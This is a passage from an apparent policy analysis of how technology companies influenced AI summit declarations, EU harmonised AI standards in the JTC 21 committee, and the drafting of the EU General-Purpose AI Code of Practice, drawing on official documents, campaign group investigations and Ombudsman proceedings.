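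Britain declined to sign the Paris statement the next day. Nothing reported from the redacted documents concerns the statement's wording or whether Britain should sign it, so the timing is only suggestive of influence. The documents do show that three developers could reach the minister shortly before Britain declined, which few civil society groups could have managed.

### New Delhi

India's government prepared the fourth summit, held in February 2026. The previous December, Carnegie India, a think tank, organised an official preparatory event with the foreign ministry. More than 200 people took part in its closed sessions, and over 1,200 followed the public ones. Industry leaders and civil society representatives attended, but their attendance does not show who commented on a draft declaration, or whether anyone outside government saw one.

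EU papers show that the wording of the AI Impact Summit declaration was settled in substance by 10 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records the Commission's announcement in January that it would enter talks on the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft of 10 February, and its *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) contains the version of 13 February. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) differs from both only in details such as spelling and grammar. Nothing of substance changed during the summit, even though more than a hundred senior executives were in New Delhi. Companies could have influenced the text only before 10 February, and no version from that period is public.

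*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, says that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group believes that "external pressure" softened parts of the declaration but does not say whose. If the renaming happened, it happened by 10 February, because the draft of that date already has the new name. DGA Group also notes that the final text leaves out "inclusivity", a theme of the Indian prime minister's speech. The February draft also left it out.

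Comparing the New Delhi Declaration with the Bletchley Declaration reveals more than comparing the late drafts. At Bletchley in 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and working out how to address them were "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", but did not mention any action to address them. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times, once in a passage recognising "industry-led voluntary measures".

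That phrase sounds more like something a company might have written than anything else in the four summits' known texts. It endorses self-regulation, whereas the Bletchley Declaration placed a special responsibility on developers. But the American government also opposed international AI rules, and could easily have asked for the phrase for its own reasons.

Critics called the New Delhi summit's declaration too generic to protect the public (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026). *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) places the summit in the context of poorer countries offering resources, land and access to their populations to help AI expand. According to DGA Group, many people concerned with AI safety attended, but they discussed biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control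 mostly at side events.

### Why governments may have changed the subject themselves

Between 2023 and 2026 the focus of the summits moved from safety towards investment and adoption. Many companies had reason to welcome the change, but governments had strong reasons of their own to make it.

The clearest case is Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that about 60 countries and organisations signed. The American government warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to the Oman Observer. The draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability also did not suit the Trump administration. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that signing such a text would not be in the administration's interests. A year later the United States signed the New Delhi statement, which did not include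 the word "inclusivity" and contained nothing binding. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI".

Britain gave a different reason for not signing the Paris statement, which it thought did too little on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reported that a minister denied Britain was siding with the United States. In The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025), the prime minister's spokesman said the country would sign only what was in its national interest. At home, the government put innovation first in its new AI plan and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. An objection on security grounds fits these changes, but a wish to stay close to Washington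 would fit them too.

The governments hosting the summits wanted investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the change from "safety" to "action" in the Paris summit's name as a turn towards AI adoption, and the EU announced billions of euros for its own AI industry there. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) presents competition between states as the event's main theme. At the summit in India, the conglomerates Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion for AI infrastructure, several American companies announced investments, and the American government promoted its own AI exports.

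The organisers of the New Delhi summit also held back the declaration for a day to get as many signatures as possible. "We are just trying to maximize the number," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The published list has 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Getting all of them to agree would have weakened most texts on AI risk, even if companies had played no part.

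Access alone does not explain the wording, because it should have made the Bletchley text the weakest. Nine developers had a session there with the prime minister and had been talking to officials for weeks, yet the text was the strongest of the declarations on the dangers of advanced models. The signatories of the open letter would reply that this proves little because a focus on distant dangers suited developers better than rules on the harms their products were already causing. That may be right about the choice of topic in 2023, but it does not explain why governments later dropped the topic while companies still had access to them.

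State and company interests are also hard to separate. A government that hopes for a data centre may avoid language that could annoy the company that would build it. Readers of the published drafts and meeting records cannot tell whether a government avoided such language for this reason or only because it wanted economic growth.

### Advice without a veto: the UN body and the safety report

People from companies had a defined role in preparing two other international documents. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members included employees of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, alongside government officials, academics and people from civil society. One of the two chairs, James Manyika, was a senior Google executive. Members served in a personal capacity, and their recommendations did not bind governments.

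In its final report of September 2024, the body proposed an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Member states adopted both ideas that month in a UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact, and the Paris draft reaffirmed them. The body did not propose an agency with powers to enforce rules on AI, though it said that states might need one if the risks grew. Both developers and governments that dislike international oversight had reason to welcome that, and there is no public record of who argued for what. Company employees on such a body can argue against a proposal before anyone writes it down, though they cannot veto it.

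Companies are less involved in writing the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. The British government proposed the report in papers circulated with the Bletchley draft. Under the proposal, it would summarise existing research without recommending policy, and each country would nominate experts to a panel. Clifford told MPs that the government had asked countries not to choose people "with big commercial interests". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became the report's chair.

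The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its reviewers, along with civil society groups. The independent authors had full discretion over the content, and they kept the final decision in the second edition, published in February 2026 shortly before the New Delhi summit.

This arrangement makes good use of companies' technical knowledge. A reviewer at a frontier developer can point out that a draft misdescribes how a safety test works, and the authors can correct the passage without accepting the reviewer's view of how serious the risk is. The report sets no duties, so reviewers have none to weaken, but a company could still gain if the report played down evidence of danger.

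Outsiders cannot check whether that has happened in either edition, because the names of the reviewing organisations are public but their comments and the authors' replies are not. Clifford compared the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes reviewers' comments and authors' replies for its own reports.

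## Company seats on the committees that write technical standards

Company employees on a standards committee can write the clauses, whereas company reviewers of the International AI Safety Report could only comment on it. This matters most for the EU's harmonised standards on AI, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Frontier developers still have a stake in the standards work, because other firms build the developers' models into high-risk systems and because a later standard on general-purpose models could replace the Code.

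### How a harmonised standard is made

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, among other things, but it leaves the details to standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and enclosed a separate answer from CEN-CENELEC:

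1. The Commission requests a standard. It sent its request on AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025.
2. Experts in one of JTC 21's five working groups write a draft. National standards bodies appoint these experts.
3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment.
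4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only then does the standard give a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and member states can still object afterwards.

The Commission also watches the drafting through seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers, who may advise but not vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission has since promised to check every draft before it goes to public enquiry, according to the December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*.

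The European Commission can reject a standard that does not comply with the law, but says it may not interfere in the technical content of one that does. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, conclude that the Commission has robust ways to steer standard-setters, but that using them could damage the legitimacy of the system.

### How companies gain weight in the committee

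A company joins a standards committee by paying a membership fee to a national standards body, and a multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standards. One of them had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed an AI standards committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Consultants make these patterns harder to spot because they do not have to disclose their clients.

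Staff time probably matters more than fees. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and one participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties says that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame". Company policies shaped the Seoul commitments in much the same way.

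Some company employees also hold influential positions. Microsoft staff regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). The head of a delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can argue for it more or less forcefully. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Hosting a meeting is much weaker evidence of influence than drafting a clause. The Commission pointed out that the national standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin.

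The EU pays four organisations to represent other interests in standard-setting: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, for work on all subjects, not only AI. None of the four has a vote, but Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on widening participation.

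Secrecy makes it hard to tell how far companies use these advantages. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent, and working documents must stay inside the participating bodies. Even the Commission says it cannot see who employs the experts, because the online platform shows only which national body appointed them. Outsiders therefore cannot routinely obtain a company's dated request and compare it with the next draft, as readers of the Code's published drafts could try to do.

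The Commission defends industry's presence by arguing that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It also argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether. Those are good reasons to let company engineers take part, but they do not justify hiding who employs them. An engineer's knowledge of testing would be just as useful if the public knew the engineer worked for Microsoft.

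### Counting the members

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify the members of JTC 21. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as members, and looked through sources such as conference profiles. They identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

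Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American firms, including four each at Microsoft and IBM and two at Amazon. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, but two of them had recently left the company. The investigation names nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields including telecoms and medical devices. The 55% therefore covers businesses of all kinds, and frontier developers account for only a small part of it.

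The researchers' count missed more than a quarter of the registered experts. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the total at more than 200. The researchers also could not confirm that everyone who claimed membership had it. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises membership online, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from advertising it than a civil servant does, which would inflate the commercial share. On the other hand, the count gives an occasional attendee the same weight as someone whose employer pays for full-time work on standards.

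In that response the Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a survey that JTC 21's task group had run from March 2025.

The two counts may differ mainly because of how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, but a self-employed consultant could well tick "independent" in a survey. Without the 24 consultancy representatives, the company share of the 143 drops from 55% to 38%. The survey may also have reached different people, or the membership may have changed. Outsiders cannot check this because the survey results are on a platform closed to the public.

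Figures for the national committees are more reliable, because the French, British and Dutch bodies publish their members' names or affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory put the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members in Britain. These committees decide how their countries vote, so their make-up matters more to the outcome than that of JTC 21 itself.

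### Texts from the international committee

JTC 21 sometimes starts from existing international texts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes AI standards for the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose agreements with their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, give priority to international texts if they meet European legal and market needs. At the end of 2023, direct adoptions of ISO standards made up 35% of CEN's catalogue, and IEC standards made up 81% of CENELEC's.

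Companies appear to have an even larger role in SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. No recent membership figures are public, but interviewees who had worked in both committees said large technology companies dominated the international one almost entirely. The EU-funded organisations have no automatic right to attend. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person, so ETUC relied on the meeting's documents to report on it.

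JTC 21 can adopt a finished SC 42 standard unchanged. It can also run a joint project led by SC 42, as it is doing for the logging of events in AI systems and the evaluation of language software. European drafters can instead borrow passages from SC 42's work for their own texts. In a 2024 progress chart, CEN-CENELEC rated more than a third of the standards in preparation as highly or very highly similar to international ones. The chart listed editors for seven of the international standards, and six of those editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

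Adopting international standards lets a company that sells in thirty countries use one set of procedures. The European Commission says that some of these standards suit European law, partly because European experts helped to write them. Their main weakness for EU use is that they often contain recommendations where the EU needs requirements. Only requirements can give a presumption of conformity, because a company cannot show that it meets the law by following advice it was free to ignore. An expert who sits on both committees attributed the recommendations to lobbying by technology companies, which wanted to avoid the cost of requirements.

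### Two definitions of risk

The word "risk" is disputed because ISO and the AI Act define it differently. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which usually means the objectives of the organisation using the standard. SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on that approach. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

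Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 400 older applicants a year. The company that makes it expects four of them to sue, at a total cost of €80,000, while correcting the tool would cost €300,000. If the company considers only the risk to its own finances, it will leave the tool alone. The AI Act's definition of risk includes the harm to all 400 people who lost a fair chance of a job, even though few of them will ever find out.

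Under the ISO definition, a company may make respect for rights one of its objectives, but it would then decide how much weight to give those rights against sales, whereas the law sets that priority for it.

The sharpest disagreement was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The expert who sits on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, objected that the standard deals with organisations and their processes, whereas the Act deals with products.

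Civil society's objection went further. The same expert said that ISO's definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". ETUC's Natalia Giorgi asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical terms, and whether private parties with a financial interest should do it. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two French researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, point out that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023) had already warned in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy for such decisions.

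The Commission agreed with the critics about the definition of risk, but not about the use of standards. In January 2025 it said that risk in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation. It later ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duties because of its concept of risk and its overall objective.

JTC 21 went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from it elsewhere. The working group agreed unanimously on the resulting draft on 14 October 2025. ETUC had helped to develop it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. On 31 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of the text as EN 18286, the first standard supporting the Act. European bodies also put ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate enquiry for adoption as an ordinary standard. Companies could choose to follow ISO/IEC 42001, but it would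 not cover all the Act's requirements.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have been a dilution because it would have shifted attention away from harm to the public and toward harm to the company. The push for it failed because Commission officials and other experts noticed the problem and had the power to insist on a change. The line-by-line solution also kept the useful parts of the companies' preferred text. It is harder to know how often less conspicuous borrowed phrases have entered standards unnoticed, because the arguments over individual clauses are confidential.

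The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has taken longer. Its drafters worked through more than 400 requests to reconsider the text, then finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). To save time, they had set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks, planning to take it up as a separate project in 2026. An undated list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows EN 18286 as published, the risk-management standard as still under development, and a checklist of AI risks as a planned technical report. Technical reports offer information without setting requirements. If the checklist is the postponed catalogue, a provider could follow the standard without working through a common list of possible harms to people.

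### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose experts' employers, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September.

The dispute was partly about who was responsible for the standards. In January 2025 the Commission had said that it was not responsible for their content or for how CEN-CENELEC produced them. In its opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman called this "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In its reply of February 2026 the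 Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content was not its responsibility.

The Commission was less willing to compromise on secrecy. In 2024 the Court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission argued that this did not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman replied in April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled either way on drafting documents. The Ombudsman also asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to require more openness.

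The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The decision supports the view that public officials have a real check on the resulting standards. The confidentiality rules remain in force unless the Commission and the standards bodies change them.

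### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but none was ready by that autumn, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC therefore changed the procedure at a meeting on 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a standard went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, after publication.

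Some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and the chair drew up a plan to address them. The changes could increase or reduce company influence. A small drafting group of "already-active" experts favours organisations that can spare staff, and postponing comments weakens the one stage at which anybody may object to the text. But dropping the vote takes a decision away from national committees with many company members. CEN-CENELEC stressed that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, though its announcement did not name the drafting group's members.

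On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available. This was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the burden of EU digital rules. The resulting amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

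The Commission's stated reason for the postponement was that the standards were late, but this did not make the postponement unavoidable. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance. The wish to reduce the burden on business was a separate reason for the postponement.

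### Whether companies gain from delay

Providers of high-risk systems gain at least 16 months before the duties apply. Companies that prefer international standards may benefit further, because customers can get used to ISO/IEC 42001 before the European alternatives are complete. Smaller firms benefit less, because they depend more on a standard to work out what the law requires. Any firm that prepared for August 2026 has paid for compliance earlier than its competitors now have to.

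Some companies benefited from the delay, but that does not show that they caused it. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies might be slowing JTC 21 deliberately to keep the work at the international level, though they offered no documentary proof. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is better established. It held up work on quality management for more than a year, so company advocacy contributed to the delay, whether or not delay was the aim.

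There were several other causes. The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. It issued its original request before the law was final, and its full review of the drafts came 21 months later. When officials examined the cybersecurity draft in 2025, they asked for so many improvements that the drafters had to rewrite it. The committee was also trying to turn fundamental rights into requirements that a company could test, which no harmonised standard had done before.

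The delays fit a shortage of people better than a campaign of obstruction. The quality management standard, which large companies fought over most openly, was the first to appear. If deliberate obstruction had been the main cause, it would probably have been among the last. The standards on datasets and on bias did not yet have a working draft in December 2025, and ETUC noted that the one on datasets needed more contributions.

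The test is not conclusive, because a company can also slow a standard by not sending anyone to work on it, which outsiders can't distinguish from a shortage of experts. Attendance lists and dated comments would help, but JTC 21 does not publish them.

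## Who had access to the drafting of the EU Code

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code. Companies can write clauses of technical standards, but here they could only comment on drafts, like the other participants. Critics object that providers could talk directly to the experts, while most other participants could not. They also allege that some companies saw the final text before the public did.

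### The procedure

Until 25 August 2024, the European AI Office took applications to help draft the Code. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) allowed a provider to apply if it offered a model in the EU or was taking genuine steps to do so. A civil society group needed a physical presence in the EU and had to represent people the Code would affect. An American developer could therefore join because of its product, but an American consumer group without a European office had to prove relevant expertise. Academics and other independent experts could apply from anywhere, but took part as individuals.

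The Office then appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid and had to declare their interests. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* (Farrell and Shamir, 2024) lists their backgrounds. Most were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, and a few worked for policy research centres. One vice-chair had worked at DeepMind, but none of the 13 worked for a provider at the time.

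The chairs published three drafts for comment. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Draft | Published | Working groups met | Provider workshops | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | Week of 18 November | 23 October, before publication | About two weeks after publication |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | Week of 13 January 2025 | Week of 20 January | 15 January |
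| Third | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March | 30 March |

The European Commission counted the March workshops as the fourth round, so providers had one more round than the table shows. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline, without publishing another draft for comment. By then the Commission had counted over 1,400 participants, including representatives of member states, and more than 1,600 written submissions.

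### Two ways of being heard

Providers had their own workshops and could also do everything other participants could. The AI Office justified this by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code. That is a better reason to consult them on what is workable than on how much risk is acceptable.

Providers also had an earlier start, meeting the chairs in a workshop three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs based that draft on the workshop and on a public consultation. Anyone could answer the consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions, but only providers had a dedicated workshop at this stage. Because the workshop took place before the first draft, comparing the published drafts cannot reveal its effect.

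The working groups were much larger. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports about 300 participants in each, with ten preselected speakers per meeting. The other participants submitted questions beforehand on Slido, an online platform, and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. They could not unmute themselves or type in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said they could respond to speakers only with emojis.

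This account of the meetings comes largely from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 30 April 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl. Some of the restrictions were probably unavoidable, since 300 people cannot all speak in one online meeting. But the AI Office could have held smaller workshops for civil society in each round, as it did for providers. Instead, it held only one, after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials said at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible, although the chairs later made substantial ones. MediaLaws reports that civil society had no workshop, but van der Geest's account is more specific, and the Commission had announced in March that the chairs planned to invite civil society groups.

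Participants also struggled to find out what others were arguing. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the European Commission promised to give minutes of the provider workshops to everyone in the plenary, the full body of participants. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes. If so, a consumer group would not have known about a company's claim that a test was too expensive, and could not have rebutted it.

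Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. During meetings she wrote down the names on her screen, then looked them up afterwards to find allies. For a later code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission published both working-group minutes and a participant list, so publishing them was evidently feasible.

Short deadlines favoured organisations with large staffs. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and 19 days for the third, and the longer period for the second included Christmas. They sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the whole process. The technology industry also complained about haste, for instance in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, but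 companies with policy departments could meet the deadlines more easily.

### How strong the campaigners' evidence is

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobby papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta. They also used a reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen of those companies, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

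Both are campaign groups, and they do not say how many people they interviewed. Several sources were anonymous, and the named ones came mostly from organisations that wanted a stricter Code. The Commission had not replied to the groups' questions by publication. Claims about missing minutes, or about officials avoiding controversial questions on Slido, therefore rely on the accounts of disappointed participants. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that its representatives gave interviews, but they were among the critics.

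The AI Office itself announced the provider workshops in July 2024, so the main finding does not depend on anonymous sources. In Kroet's Euronews report on the investigation, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used "the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops as something providers had "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission could not credibly say that access was equal, though it could have defended unequal access by arguing that the Code binds only providers.

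In the same investigation, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society gained a place and providers gained direct access, since the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

### Whether developers were outnumbered

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". An unsigned lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", though at most a few of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs fit that description.

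The published figures on participation appear to conflict. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* puts industry experts at roughly 20% of participants. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from the European pro-democracy organisation EPD, puts industry at nearly half and civil society organisations at 11%. Neither source gives its counting method.

Both figures could be right if CSIS counted people and EPD counted organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, out of about 1,000 participants. Many of the others were presumably academics and experts taking part as individuals. If 200 of the 400 organisations were businesses or trade associations with one representative each, industry would make up half the organisations but a fifth of the people.

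The match is only rough. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, puts the total for the first round at nearly 1,400 participants. The same 200 businesses would make up 14% of that total.

Definitions may also account for some of the difference. The AI Office's feedback form, as filled in by The App Association (2024), divided businesses into model providers, firms that build on the models, and other industry organisations. CSIS does not mention trade associations in its breakdown of industry, and leaving them out would lower industry's share. It also counts rightsholder groups as civil society, whereas the form lists them separately.

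Google was right about the numbers in either case. The list of companies invited to the provider workshops had just over 30 names, a tiny fraction of the participants. But the chairs did not put the text to a vote, so being outnumbered did the developers little harm. Numbers mattered mainly on Slido, where a large group could push its questions to the top, and the companies had another way to reach the chairs.

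CSIS makes a better argument for the developers, warning that a voluntary code written against their wishes would be "a void and purposeless exercise". This justifies giving developers a disproportionately large share of the chairs' time, but not withholding the minutes.

### The contractors

The AI Office also hired outside help from the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

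- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the Code.
- **Intellera** has belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others.
- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

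Earlier reporting said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. That could be literally true if its paying clients were the French companies using Copilot and Microsoft was only a partner. Wavestone would still have had a commercial interest in Copilot's success.

The seriousness of these ties depends on what the contractors did. In its call, the AI Office described their work as logistical and administrative, "such as consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks, because a chair with hundreds of submissions to read may rely on the summary and might not see an argument that a consultant left out. Nobody has presented evidence of a slanted summary, and the chairs could have consulted the original comments.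 Wavestone declined to say which tasks the consortium performed, citing its customers' privacy.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Demmke considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

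On 4 June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They relied on the Commission's tender rules, which barred bidders with conflicting interests that might "negatively affect the contract performance". They could also point to a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman ruled on this complaint. The November 2026 decision concerned a separate complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory about standards.

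### The last three months

The chairs finished the text in private after comments on the third draft had closed. On 30 June, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a small number of leading American companies had obtained bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. They did not name the companies or the source of their claim.

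Five members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint after publication. In a letter quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they protested that "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while Parliament was not consulted. The letter gives the allegation some support, but "reportedly" suggests that the members had no direct knowledge, and their complaint was about most providers rather than a few American ones. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the Nemitz and Oueslati article when describing industry's role in the Code, but this is not independent confirmation because Oueslati is an author of both works.

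Showing the text to future signatories would not be improper in itself, since the Commission needed to know whether they would sign. The AI Office had planned from the start to let providers tell it this at a closing plenary. Other participants would have heard the companies' objections there, but could not hear them in a bilateral meeting.

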